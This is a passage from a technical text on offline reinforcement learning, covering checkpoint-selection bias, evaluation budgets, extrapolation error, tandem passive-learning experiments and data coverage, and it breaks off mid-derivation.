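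Random actions can't explain the difference, because TD3+BC's policy always takes the same action in the same state. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the learned policy reaches states that the data cover poorly, where it could not try actions and correct its mistakes. They averaged the last ten tests to get a steadier score, but someone who deploys a policy has to choose one checkpoint, which may perform worse than that average.

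Agarwal and colleagues instead reported each Atari run's best live score, which amounts to early stopping, or keeping the policy from before the decline. They acknowledge that "true" offline learning would require choosing the stopping point and the hyperparameters without the live game.

### Why the best of twenty looks too good

Choosing the highest score also exaggerates it. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that are all equally good, with a true average score of 60. Single episodes vary around this average with a standard deviation of 20, and the researcher tests each policy for ten episodes. The average of ten episodes then has a standard error of 20 / √10 = 6.3. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected best score is

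$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] = \mu + c_n \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here μ is the true average, σ is the standard deviation of a single episode, *m* is the number of episodes per policy, and *n* is the number of policies. The constant $c_n$ is the expected largest value among *n* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 20 policies, $c_n$ is 1.87, so the winner should score about 60 + 1.87 × 6.3 = 71.8, although it is no better than the others.

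| Policies tested | Expected best score, 10 episodes each | Expected best score, 100 episodes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 65.4 | 61.7 |
| 20 | 71.8 | 63.7 |
| 200 | 77.4 | 65.5 |

Suppose a new algorithm gets 20 tries, the baseline gets three, and each policy is tested on ten episodes. If only the best score for each algorithm is reported, the new one will seem about 6 points better even if the two are equally good. Testing the best policy again on new episodes removes the bias, because its expected score is then its true average of 60.

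Testing on new episodes doesn't help if the differences come from training seeds. One run may have produced a better policy, which will do well again in a second test, even though its settings were no better than the others'. To find out whether the settings are good, the researcher has to train again with new seeds.

Checkpoints from a single run resemble each other, so choosing the best of 200 inflates the score less than the table suggests. Agarwal and colleagues' Atari tests were also long, which reduces the noise. But their longer training runs had more checkpoints to choose from, so some of the gain from extra training may come from selection.

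### Counting the live tests

A learner that works well only with the right settings may be a poor choice for someone who can test just one or two policies on a real machine. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, propose reporting how good the best policy would be for each online evaluation budget, the number of policies a user can afford to run. If a search has produced *N* policies with scores $V_1 \leq \dots \leq V_N$, the expected best of *b* policies picked at random is

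$$\hat{\theta}_b = \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i \left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^b - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^b\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the probability that policy *i* is the best of the *b* picked, where the same policy can be picked more than once. Suppose one algorithm scores 50 with each of three settings and another scores 10, 50 and 80. The first is better with a budget of one, scoring 50 against an expected 46.7, but the second is better with a budget of two, with an expected score of 62.2 against 50.

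Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied the formula to published results on Hopper. The scores in this table are raw returns. CRR and BREMEN are two more offline algorithms.

| Learner | 1 policy | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | All settings (number tried) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | 2,179 (3) |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 (30) |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,477 | 1,545 | 1,636 | 1,668 (12) |
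| BREMEN | 883 | 1,148 | 1,318 | 1,439 | 1,691 | 1,795 (12) |

Reporting only the best result would put CQL 30 per cent ahead of copying, but CQL had ten times as many settings to choose from. Copying was slightly ahead when no more than three policies could be tested. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov then tried the same number of settings for copying, CQL and TD3+BC on tasks from industrial control, finance and energy management. Copying was still competitive when only a few policies could be tested.

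Later algorithms show similar reversals. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports results for TD3+BC, IQL and its own algorithm, ReBRAC, by how many policies a user could test. On medium data for Hopper, IQL scored 19 points higher than TD3+BC with one policy tested and 3 points lower with three.

Jackson and colleagues argue that many papers don't say which problem they are solving. They distinguish four versions of offline learning:

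- The researcher trains one policy and deploys it without any live test.
- The researcher trains several policies and uses live tests to choose one before deployment.
- The researcher deploys one of several policies and switches between them according to how they perform.
- The researcher deploys one policy and continues to train it on the new data.

Jackson and colleagues find that many papers report results for the second version but not the number of live tests used. Some also choose different hyperparameter ranges for each task, and so in effect test a different method on each one. Jackson and colleagues therefore define a method as an algorithm together with a range for each hyperparameter that stays the same across all datasets.

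Their evaluation also counts single episodes, because a user with a real robot rarely gets an exact average for each policy. They train 20 policies per algorithm and record many episodes of each. For each simulated search, they draw eight of the 20, and a bandit algorithm chooses which policy to test next, seeing one recorded episode at a time. After each episode, they look up the true average of the policy that currently seems best. They repeat the search 500 times.

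They compared ten algorithms on nine datasets in this way, and none did well on all of them. ReBRAC was best at one or more budgets on five datasets, and IQL was on four. Three of the algorithms learn a model of the environment. Earlier papers had tested these three only on walking and running robots, and they failed to beat copying on any other kind of task.

More testing sometimes led to a worse choice of policy. On medium data for Hopper, some ReBRAC policies, which Jackson and colleagues call distractor policies, scored lower on average than the best ones but had a higher maximum score. Suppose a good policy always scores 100, while a distractor scores 105 half the time and 40 otherwise. After one episode of each, the distractor looks better half the time, and if the user tests three such distractors, the chance that at least one looks better is 87.5 per cent. The user has to test the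 same policies repeatedly to find the mistake.

### Evaluating a policy without running it

Off-policy evaluation tries to avoid live tests by estimating a policy's return from recorded data. One approach reweights recorded episodes with importance weights, but these vary enormously when episodes are long. Another is fitted Q evaluation, which works much like Q-learning except that the target uses the action that the candidate policy π would take next, instead of the best one:

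$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

After fitting these values to the dataset, the evaluator averages the Q-values of the candidate's first actions over the starting states. In the corridor, if the dataset includes episodes that reach each exit, this average is 2 for a policy that always goes left and 8.1 for one that always goes right. If every recorded episode ends at the left exit, the data don't determine the value of going right. A network will still output a number for it, and if that number happens to be 9, the evaluator will choose the policy that always goes right without any evidence for it. The estimate is therefore least reliable for policies that differ most from the behaviour in the data, including any that would perform much better than that behaviour.

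Evidence on how well such methods work is mixed. In an early study that *JumpStart* describes, Paine and colleagues trained 2,560 policies on ten control tasks and found that fitted Q evaluation could often rank them. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared it with two simpler rules on their industrial, financial and energy tasks. One selects the policy whose Q-values best satisfy their own update equation on held-out data, and the other selects the policy whose actions are closest to the recorded ones. No method was best in every case. Choosing at random was competitive when the budget was small, and in some cases it was the best method. Staying close to the recorded actions often worked reasonably well, but it tends to reject policies that improve on the data by acting differently.

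Recent benchmark studies still rely on the simulator. *JumpStart* trained 162,864 policies and tested each for 100 episodes, about 16 million live episodes in total. Younis and colleagues used live scores to choose their best checkpoints and warn that the results are optimistic. Off-policy evaluation can help narrow a list of candidates, but it isn't yet reliable enough to replace live tests for comparing algorithms.

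### Whether a ranking holds on other datasets

A ranking of algorithms may not hold on other datasets, even if the algorithms were carefully tuned. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* compared ten algorithms on 57 datasets for robots and other continuous-control tasks, trying about 200 settings for most algorithm-dataset pairs. It then drew thousands of random subsets of the datasets. The winner differed from that of the full collection in about a quarter of the subsets with ten datasets and about 15 per cent of those with 20. Many well-known papers used collections of this size, and a researcher who chose the datasets after seeing the results could make any of several algorithms come first.

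Tuning can also reverse a result. On 49 datasets, the algorithm BCQ scored higher than IQL with settings at or near those in the original papers, but IQL scored higher after tuning. Scores improved mostly within the first 25 to 50 settings tried, while the ranking took longer to stabilize. On Atari, the best of the five algorithms tested was a form of imitation, which copies the actions in the dataset and can leave out the episodes with the lowest returns.

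The source of the data also matters. *JumpStart* grouped its datasets by who or what had produced them, such as people, scripted controllers or trained agents. It then compared the rankings of algorithms across groups using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average τ between sources was only 0.17, compared with about 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. A ranking from one source therefore seems to be a poor guide to the ranking on another, although the groups were small, which makes these figures uncertain.

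Newer benchmarks change the tasks as well as the data. OGBench, for example, has 85 datasets for tasks in which the agent must reach a given goal, and some test whether the agent can combine parts of different episodes. An algorithm's rank on D4RL may be a poor predictor of its rank on OGBench, even if every score on both benchmarks is reproducible.

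## Why the same data can teach one agent and fail another

Offline DQN scored lower than the online DQN agent whose Atari play it learned from, although the dataset contained everything that agent had discovered. The online agent acted on its value estimates throughout training and could learn from the results, while the offline agent acts on its estimates only during evaluation, after its training has ended.

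### An error that the data cannot correct

Suppose an agent has two actions in a single state, and the episode ends after either. Action A is worth 1.0, and the agent has tried it often enough to estimate this accurately. Action B is worth 0.2, but the agent has never tried it, and its network estimates the value at 1.3. An online agent takes B, because B has the higher estimate, and gets 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate for B falls to 1.3 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 1.3) = 0.75. This is less than 1.0, so the agent returns to A after one episode.

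However long an offline agent trains on data that contain only A, its estimate for A will stay at 1.0, and it will have no data to correct its overestimate of B. It therefore keeps choosing B in evaluation and earns 0.2 every time.

The online agent corrected this mistake without random actions or an exploration bonus. It took the action that looked best and learned from the result that its estimate was wrong.

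*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) named this problem extrapolation error. It occurs when a learner gives unrealistic values to states and actions that appear rarely or never in its data. The paper traces the error to three related causes. First, the data may have no record of an action. Second, when an action's results are random, the data may contain too few of them to be representative. Third, training gives more weight to common transitions, so a network may fit those well but misjudge the ones that the new policy would meet.

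Bootstrapping can carry the error to actions that the data cover well. Suppose in an earlier state the agent can stop and collect 1.0 or move on to the state with A and B. With γ = 0.9, moving on is worth 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9, so stopping is better. But the agent computes 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, moves on, takes B and ends up with 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Thousands of records of moving on would not help, because every update on them uses the same inflated estimate of B in its target.

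The risk grows with the number of actions, because the agent takes whichever has the highest estimate. If each untried action independently has a 10 per cent chance of being estimated above 1.0, two untried actions mislead the agent 19 per cent of the time and 17 mislead it 83 per cent. Robots have a continuous range of motor commands, so no dataset can contain them all. According to *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), extrapolation is much harder outside the range of the recorded commands than in the gaps between them. For example, if the value rises from 0.5 at a command of 0 to 1.0 at a command of 0.4, and the data stop there, a network that extends the line will estimate the value of a command of 1 as 1.75. Layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, did not reliably prevent this.

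### The decision problem in the batch

When an agent keeps its estimates in a table, one can say exactly what it learns from a fixed dataset. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that Q-learning on a batch converges to the best values for a decision problem implied by the batch. This problem has the same states and actions as the real environment, but its transition probabilities are the frequencies in the data:

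$$p_{\mathcal{B}}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a \to s')}{n(s,a)}$$

Here *n*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the batch records action *a* in state *s*, and the numerator counts only the times that action led to *s*′. If the batch has no record of an action in a state, then in the implied problem that action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table.

When a corridor dataset contains only exits to the left, an agent whose table starts at zero goes left, because going right from cell 1 ends the implied problem with a reward of 0. Going left is the correct answer to the problem in the batch. An agent whose table starts at 3 goes right instead, for a reward of 3 that does not exist in the corridor.

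Random outcomes cause a different error. Suppose an action leads half the time to a state worth 2 and otherwise to a state worth nothing. Without discounting, the action is worth 1.0. If three of its four records happen to show the good outcome, the learner will value it at 1.5 however long it trains. For a policy π, Fujimoto and colleagues define the extrapolation error Δ as the true value minus the value in the implied problem, and show that

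$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(p(s' \mid s,a) - p_{\mathcal{B}}(s' \mid s,a)\big)\big(r + \gamma Q^{\pi}_{\mathcal{B}}(s',\pi(s'))\big) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\Delta(s',\pi(s'))$$

The first sum is the error from wrong transition probabilities, which is (0.5 − 0.75) × 2 = −0.5 in the example. The second sum is the error carried back to the action from later states.

In a deterministic environment, a single record of a transition gives its probability exactly, so a policy that takes only recorded actions has no extrapolation error. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore change Q-learning so that the target considers only actions recorded in the batch for the next state. If every next state in the batch either ends the episode or has a recorded action of its own, this version finds the best policy that the data support, which is at least as good as the policy that collected them. In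 the example of A and B, it would choose A.

These guarantees don't extend to learners that share values between states. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions. The best behaviour is to press a button in the first state for a reward of 1, return from the second state for no reward, and repeat. The batch contains one accurate record of each of these steps. A learner that estimates an action's value by averaging over similar recorded states has only one record to use for each action, so it gives that action the same value in both states. With γ = 0.9, the learner values pressing at 5.26 and returning at 4.74. It therefore presses in both states, although pressing earns nothing in the second.

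### Three tests on simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues looked for the same failure in a deep network. They used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an off-policy actor-critic algorithm, on Hopper and other simulated robots. In each of three tests, a DDPG agent that never acted during training learned from data that another DDPG agent had collected:

- In the final-buffer test, the collector trained for a million steps with heavy noise on its actions and stored every transition. A new agent then learned from the whole store.
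- In the concurrent test, two agents trained side by side from the same buffer, but only one of them acted.
- In the imitation test, a fully trained expert collected a million transitions for a new agent.

The offline agent did much worse than the collector in all three tests, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. In the imitation test, it learned only from expert behaviour, yet it soon overestimated the value of actions the expert would not take and chose them. The concurrent test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data. The collector learned well with stable value estimates, but the offline agent fell far behind in every trial.

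Fujimoto and colleagues proposed BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) as a remedy, which approximately restricts the agent to recorded actions. One network learns to generate actions like those in the data, another adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the candidate with the highest Q-value. BCQ matched or beat the collector in every test, with stable value estimates, so the data contained enough to learn from even where DDPG had failed. On two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, DDPG did learn successfully from only 5,000 steps of random actions, which were enough to cover such small environments.

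### The continuous-control reply

Agarwal and colleagues had found that ordinary off-policy learners could do well on large Atari datasets, so they looked into why these robot results conflicted with their own. They noted that Fujimoto and colleagues had tested DDPG but not newer algorithms such as TD3 and SAC. They ran their own version of the final-buffer test, recording a DDPG agent for a million steps on each of three robot tasks and training several learners on the recordings.

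Offline DDPG again did poorly. Offline TD3 did far better than the DDPG agent that had collected the data, and about as well as BCQ, even though TD3 wasn't designed for fixed datasets. TD3 trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate in its targets. If one network puts action B at 1.3 and the other at 0.6, the target uses 0.6, and B no longer looks better than A. This fails when both networks overestimate B, but that should happen less often.

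The reply shows that "off-policy algorithms fail offline" was too broad a conclusion to draw from DDPG, but it does not address the other two tests. A noisy agent's final buffer contains a wide variety of actions, while the expert's data contain few. The standard of success was also modest, because Agarwal and colleagues compared the learners with the average return of the recorded episodes, which included the collector's early failures and exploration noise. An agent can beat that average and still perform worse than the collector's final policy. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the size and diversity of the data as well as the choice of algorithm.

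### Tandem experiments

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled the movements of two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the kitten in control developed adequate vision. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) ran a similar experiment on Atari agents using Double DQN, which chooses the best next action with the current network and estimates that action's value with a frozen copy of the network.

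The tandem design has an active agent and a passive agent with different random starting weights. The active agent plays for 200 rounds of a million steps each and stores its latest million transitions. Both agents apply the same update rule to the same batches in the same order. The passive agent plays only during evaluation, and none of that play enters its training data. This is a stricter control than the concurrent test, which gave both agents the same buffer but did not fix the order of the batches.

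In most of the 57 games, the passive agent failed to learn adequately from data that had been good enough for the active one. The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent preferred, but their values for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, the agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of the stored states, on average across the games. In about 12 games, the passive network also greatly overestimated some values, and these errors grew during training.

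Ostrovski and colleagues considered three possible contributors to the gap: bootstrapping, the distribution of the data, and how a neural network generalizes. They ran most of their further tests on two easy games, Breakout and Pong, and two harder ones, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

### Identical targets, different policies

The passive agent normally computes its targets from its own estimates, so its mistakes might feed on themselves. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues replaced parts of the target with the active agent's estimates. If A and P stand for the active and passive networks and a bar marks the frozen copy, the usual target and the fully replaced one are

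$$y_{\text{own}} = r + \gamma\, \bar{Q}_P\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_P(s',a')\big), \qquad y_{\text{copied}} = r + \gamma\, \bar{Q}_A\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\big)$$

When the passive agent trains on target values copied from the active agent, both networks receive the same inputs and targets throughout training. Even so, the passive agent learned effectively only in the easiest games, such as Pong, which has only three actions. Copying the targets stopped the passive network from overestimating relative to the active one but closed only a small part of the gap in scores, so bootstrapping amplifies the errors but does not cause them in the first place.

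The case of A and B shows how identical targets can produce different behaviour. Suppose the active network starts with an estimate of 0.4 for B, and the passive network with 1.3. Both learn from the active agent's records that A is worth 1.0. The active agent never tries B and loses nothing, because B is worth less than A, while the passive agent takes B in every evaluation. If the active network had started at 1.3, it would have tried B and recorded the reward of 0.2, and the passive agent would have learned from that record too. The data correct the active agent's errors, but the passive agent makes different ones. Giving the passive agent the active agent's targets doesn't correct these, because every target is for an action that the active agent took.

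Ostrovski and colleagues found the same failure when the two agents started from the same weights. In this forked tandem design, one agent trains normally for part of the run. The experimenters then copy it and freeze the original, which keeps playing while the copy trains on the data from its play. The copy starts as a strong player and learns from data generated by the same policy it starts with, yet its performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games.

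The copy failed in this way even when it was not trying to find a better policy. In one version, it learned only to predict the frozen policy's returns, by regression on the returns that followed each recorded action, with no bootstrapping and no maximum over actions. The prediction error on the frozen policy's data fell as expected, but the performance of the policy that took the actions with the highest predicted returns collapsed. When the network started from new random weights instead, its policy never did better than random play.

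A low average error can hide this problem because alternatives are rare in the data. If an agent has 18 actions and acts at random one time in a hundred, it takes any particular non-preferred action about once in 1,800 visits to a state. An error of 1.1 on that action adds only about 0.0006 to the average error, but it is enough to change what the agent does every time it reaches the state.

### More data, different data and the agent's own data

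The table lists the other changes that Ostrovski and colleagues tried. They tested changes to the network's width and depth on simple control tasks, and the rest mainly on the four Atari games.

| Change | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| More random actions by the active agent | Smaller gap |
| Sticky actions in the game | Little change in the gap |
| Larger buffer for the passive agent | Slower decline, but still a substantial gap in the end |
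| Forked agent trained on the original's last buffer | Collapse, though slower than with data from one frozen policy |
| Adam instead of RMSProp for both agents | Both score higher, with about the same gap |
| More passive updates per active update | Worse passive performance |
| 10–20 per cent of the passive agent's data from its own play | Much smaller gap |
| 50 per cent from its own play | No gap |
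| Passive network copies the active network's outputs for every action | Much smaller gap, closed in some games |
| Wider networks | Smaller gap |
| Deeper networks | Larger gap |
| Passive agent trains only the last layer and shares the rest | No gap |

Taking more random actions and using sticky actions both make the data more varied, but only the random actions reduced the gap. Sticky actions change what the game does, but the transition still records the action the agent chose. The data therefore contain no more information about the actions the agent avoids.

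The larger buffer made the setup more like the Atari experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, in which the offline learners could use the data from a whole training run. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that this difference in size explains why those learners did so much better. Their test supports this only in part, since a larger buffer mostly delayed the passive agent's decline. The Atari study also reported each learner's best score, which a later decline does not lower.

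In the tandem test, Adam helped the active and passive agents alike. Its large improvement to offline DQN in the Atari comparison therefore may not mean that it makes an agent better at coping with fixed data in particular.

To test the effect of self-generated data, Ostrovski and colleagues let both agents play and fill separate buffers. The passive agent then drew part of each batch from its own buffer. A share of 10 to 20 per cent, or three to six transitions in a batch of 32, helped far more than a larger sample of the active agent's play, so it matters which agent chose the actions in the data. With half the data coming from its own play, the passive agent was hardly passive any more, and it performed as well as the active one.

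When the passive network instead copies the active network's outputs, it learns the active network's estimates for every action in each stored state, including actions the active agent never took there. In the earlier example, the passive agent would learn a value of 0.4 for B, which is also wrong but low enough to keep it away from B. A gap remains in some games, so even this much information about the stored states does not always make the passive agent behave like the active one.

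In the last rows of the table, the two agents share every layer of the network but the last. The passive agent then can't learn separately which screens to treat as similar, and the performance gap between the agents disappears. Ostrovski and colleagues take this as an indirect sign that the passive agent fails because it generalizes too broadly, though they didn't measure generalization itself.

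Based on these results, they tentatively conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless the algorithm includes strong safeguards. The evidence is strong for Double DQN with recent data from one agent. It is weaker for large, varied datasets and for algorithms that resist overestimation, where the Atari and TD3 results are more encouraging.

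### Agents that learn in a model of the environment

An agent could avoid some of these problems by learning how the environment works. A rule such as "this motor moves the leg forward" holds no matter which agent collected the data. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with DreamerV3 in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*. DreamerV3 learns a world model that predicts future states and rewards, then trains its policy on episodes that the model generates.

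In experiments on 31 tasks, including robot movement, object handling and simplified Atari games, an active agent trained online for a million steps per task. A tandem agent then learned from the same batches in the same order, and a passive agent had the active agent's entire buffer from the start. The offline agents often did worse than the active one, especially the tandem agent. The passive agent sometimes learned faster at first because it could use successful episodes from the beginning, and it learned simplified Space Invaders without any help.

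In a two-dimensional maze, only the active agent reached the goal. Chen and colleagues counted how often each place on each agent's final route appeared in the training data. The median count was 650 for the active agent, 54.5 for the passive one and 37 for the tandem one. The offline agents had entered places where the world model had little data and made poor predictions. In one such place, the passive agent's model reconstructed an image with the agent near the goal when it was still far away.

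An agent can fail because of its policy even when its world model is good. Chen and colleagues gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every step of training, so that only the policies could differ. The gap between the two agents almost vanished in one hopping task but stayed large in a task with a four-legged robot. The model had been trained on data from the places the active agent's policy visited, so the tandem policy could still run into errors elsewhere.

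The mix of data also made a large difference. Training on the second half of the active agent's buffer, which was mostly successful play, gave worse results than training on a sample of the same size from the whole buffer. Chen and colleagues then collected data with an agent rewarded for reaching states where several models' predictions diverged. Passive agents trained on these data generally beat the task policy that the exploring agent had trained for itself, and in some tasks they matched an ordinary online agent. On harder tasks, such as running on four legs or picking up and placing an object, pure exploration data worked much worse than ordinary task data because much of it was irrelevant to the task. On the running task, a collector rewarded for both exploration and the task produced better data for the passive agent than one rewarded only for the task.

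Small amounts of the passive agent's own experience also helped. On one schedule, the agent collected 2,000 transitions after every 20,000 steps of training, or 10 per cent of the original dataset, and this brought its performance up to the active agent's. Chen and colleagues reduced this further by letting the agent collect data only when its world model did much worse on the agent's latest evaluation episodes than on the stored data. Across the 31 tasks, this added 5.67 per cent on average and worked about as well. In the four tasks they show in detail, the share ranged from 0.5 per cent in simplified Space Invaders to 9.8 per cent in the object-placing task.

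The figure of about 6 per cent covers only the transitions added to the training data. To decide when to collect more, the system also ran four evaluation episodes every 5,000 steps, or 800 over the whole run. In two of the tasks, episodes last 500 steps, so these evaluations took 400,000 steps of live play, compared with about 57,000 steps of added training data. The result is good evidence that a little of the agent's own data can correct its errors, but it doesn't show that the whole procedure needs little interaction, although Chen and colleagues note that the checks could be run less often.

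### Ensembles that share their data

The same problem can occur among agents that all explore. In some methods, several agents take turns playing and learn from a shared buffer, in the hope that they will explore more widely by following different policies. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, trained groups of ten such agents on 55 Atari games. Each member produced a tenth of the data and learned from all of it. In most games, individual members did worse than a single Double DQN agent trained on the same amount of data.

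Letting the ten members vote on each action during evaluation often made up for the loss. Earlier studies had usually reported only the vote's results, and some had credited the gains to better exploration. But in most games where the vote beat the single agent, the individual members did much worse than the single agent, so most of the gain in those games came from voting.

To find out why ensemble members did poorly, Lin and colleagues ran a tandem test in which one agent played 90 per cent of the episodes and the other played 10 per cent. Both learned from the same batches. The agent that played less did much worse, and the gap was about as large as the gap between a single agent and an ensemble member. The two gaps also tended to be large in the same games. Ostrovski and colleagues had found that 10 to 20 per cent of an agent's own data helps greatly, but in this test 10 per cent still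 left a large gap.

The shared batches also let Lin and colleagues separate coverage from the mismatch between the data and the learner. Coverage depends only on the data, so it was the same for both agents, and only the mismatch, which also depends on the learner's policy, differed. Wider coverage still seems to help. The ensemble members scored higher than the agent with 10 per cent of the play, even though they learned from data generated by ten different policies and so probably faced a greater mismatch. Lin and colleagues leave a rigorous test of this to later work. A larger buffer reduced the members' disadvantage on two simulated robots but made little difference on most of the Atari games tested.

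Coverage can be very expensive when nobody adjusts the collection along the way. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves this for environments small enough for a table. If the experimenter must choose the collecting policy in advance, the number of episodes needed in the worst case grows in proportion to

$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\delta^2}$$

where *A* is the number of actions, *S* the number of states, *H* the length of an episode and δ the permitted shortfall from the best return. With two actions, 20 states and long episodes, the numerator is 2¹⁹, or about 524,000. An active collector avoids this exponential growth because it can use what it has learned about the first few steps to reach the later ones. This cost comes from missing experience, so it would remain even if the learner made no extrapolation errors.

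### Comparisons that remain valid

An agent that can't collect its own data therefore loses both the chance to discover new rewards and the feedback that corrects its overestimates. For this reason, Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns against treating offline learning as online learning with exploration disabled. The difference between an agent's online and offline scores doesn't measure the value of exploration alone. In the tandem tests, both agents had every discovery in their data, but their performance still differed.

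An experimenter can still compare several learners on the same dataset, provided that none of them is the run that collected it. That run has already had its errors corrected, an advantage that a new run of the same algorithm lacks. Differences in performance that are consistent across several seeds must come from the learners. They reflect how well each learner works without feedback, which depends partly on how well it avoids actions whose value it can't estimate reliably.

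Many offline algorithms are designed to do that. *SMAC* (2026) describes three common methods: keeping the policy close to the recorded actions, restricting which actions can enter the target, and lowering the estimates for unfamiliar actions. Any of these can stop the agent from choosing B when B is worth 0.2. But if B were worth 1.3, the same safeguard could stop the agent from finding that out. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still gives the spread of extrapolation errors as the reason for keeping policies close to the data.

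An offline ranking may therefore favor caution that matters less online. Suppose one learner estimates A correctly at 1.0 and B at 1.3, while a more cautious learner estimates A at 0.8 and B at 0.5. Offline, the cautious learner chooses A and earns 1.0, while the other chooses B and earns 0.2. Online, with a learning rate of 0.5, the less cautious learner would try B once, then switch to A and earn as much as the cautious one. To predict online performance, one could repeat the comparison and let each learner add a small share of its own data. If a learner's score rises sharply, it probably had errors that it couldn't correct offline. Because the learners would no longer have identical data, this check can help explain a fixed-data result but can't replace it.

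Prediction error on the recorded data is a poor measure of how well a policy performs when it is run. In the forked tandem test, this error fell while the policy's performance collapsed.

Ostrovski and colleagues suggest using the tandem design to compare learning algorithms. Several passive learners can follow the same active agent, so they all get identical data in the order an online agent would meet it. Random sampling from a fixed dataset does not reproduce the gradual change in that data. In a first trial, the team paired a passive QR-DQN learner with an active Double DQN agent. QR-DQN did much better than a passive Double DQN learner in some games and worse in others.

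## What an offline score shows about generalisation

The passive agents in the tandem tests fitted their data well but still played badly, so an offline score depends partly on how a learner handles cases outside its data. Researchers call success in those cases "generalising", but they use the word for four different claims.

| What the learner generalises to | Example in the corridor | Does a standard offline benchmark test it? |
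| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions missing from the data | The data for cell 1 contain only steps to the left, and the agent has to judge a step to the right | Yes, but mixed with unfamiliar states |
| States that only the new policy reaches | The collector never went past cell 2, and the new policy walks into cell 3 | Yes, but mixed with missing actions |
| New levels or tasks | The corridor has five cells, or the larger reward moves to the left exit | No |
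| Other datasets | The same algorithm also learns a good policy from another agent's recordings | Only if it retrains the algorithm on data from several sources |

Standard benchmarks such as D4RL and the Atari recordings train and test a policy in the same environment. A low score alone can't show whether the policy failed because it misjudged the value of an untried action or because it reached an unfamiliar state. Standard offline methods also learn to maximise only one reward, so they can't generalise to a new task at test time, according to *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025).

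Some tests fall between these categories. A starting point and a goal may each appear many times in the recorded behaviour that a policy learns to copy, but never in the same episode. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) treats the drop in performance on such pairs as a separate generalisation gap.

### An algorithm and a dataset share one score

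If *A* is an algorithm and *D* a dataset, the offline score is

$$\text{score}(A, D) = J(\pi_{A,D})$$

where $\pi_{A,D}$ is the policy that *A* learns from *D*, and *J* is its average return in the live environment. In the corridor, Q-learning scored 8.1 or 2 depending on its data, and the learner that averages returns scored only 2 on data that gave Q-learning 8.1. Neither an algorithm nor a dataset therefore has a score of its own.

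### Measuring coverage

Theorists often measure coverage with a concentrability coefficient. It compares how often a policy would take each action in each state with how often the data contain that action there:

$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the share of policy π's steps in which it takes action *a* in state *s*, and μ(*s*, *a*) is the share of transitions in the data with that state and action. Many definitions give later steps less weight, but the figures below count all steps equally. The coefficient is 1 if the data match the policy's behaviour exactly, and infinite if the policy ever takes an action that the data don't contain for that state.

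The table gives the coefficient for three corridor datasets of 100 transitions each. A policy that always goes right takes three different steps, so each step makes up a third of its behaviour.

| Dataset | Coefficient for always going left | Coefficient for always going right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 exits to the left | 1 | Infinite |
| 94 exits to the left, 2 walks to the right | 1 / 0.94 = 1.06 | 0.333 / 0.02 = 16.7 |
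| 25 exits to the left, 25 walks to the right | 1 / 0.25 = 4 | 0.333 / 0.25 = 1.33 |

The same dataset can cover one policy well and another badly. Some theorems need a low coefficient only for the best policy, while others need one for every policy the learner might consider, which is a much stronger condition. An algorithm can also consider only policies with low coefficients, but this may exclude the best one. *Interpretable performance analysis towards offline reinforcement learning* (Xi, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes the algorithm BEAR as a compromise between keeping coefficients low and keeping the best policy available.

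A researcher can rarely calculate the coefficient for a video game or a robot, because almost every recorded state is unique and the best policy's behaviour is unknown.

### Why a good network can't replace coverage

An example with two corridors shows why data coverage matters even when function approximation is perfect. The corridors differ only in the reward for leaving by the right exit, which is 10 in one and 0 in the other. The learner knows the correct Q-values for both corridors but has to work out which one it is in. It can do that only if its data includes the final step to the right.

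Suppose the data are *n* independent draws from a source in which that step has a probability of 1/(3*C*), where *C* is the coefficient for always going right. The probability that the data don't contain it is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{3C}\right)^n$$

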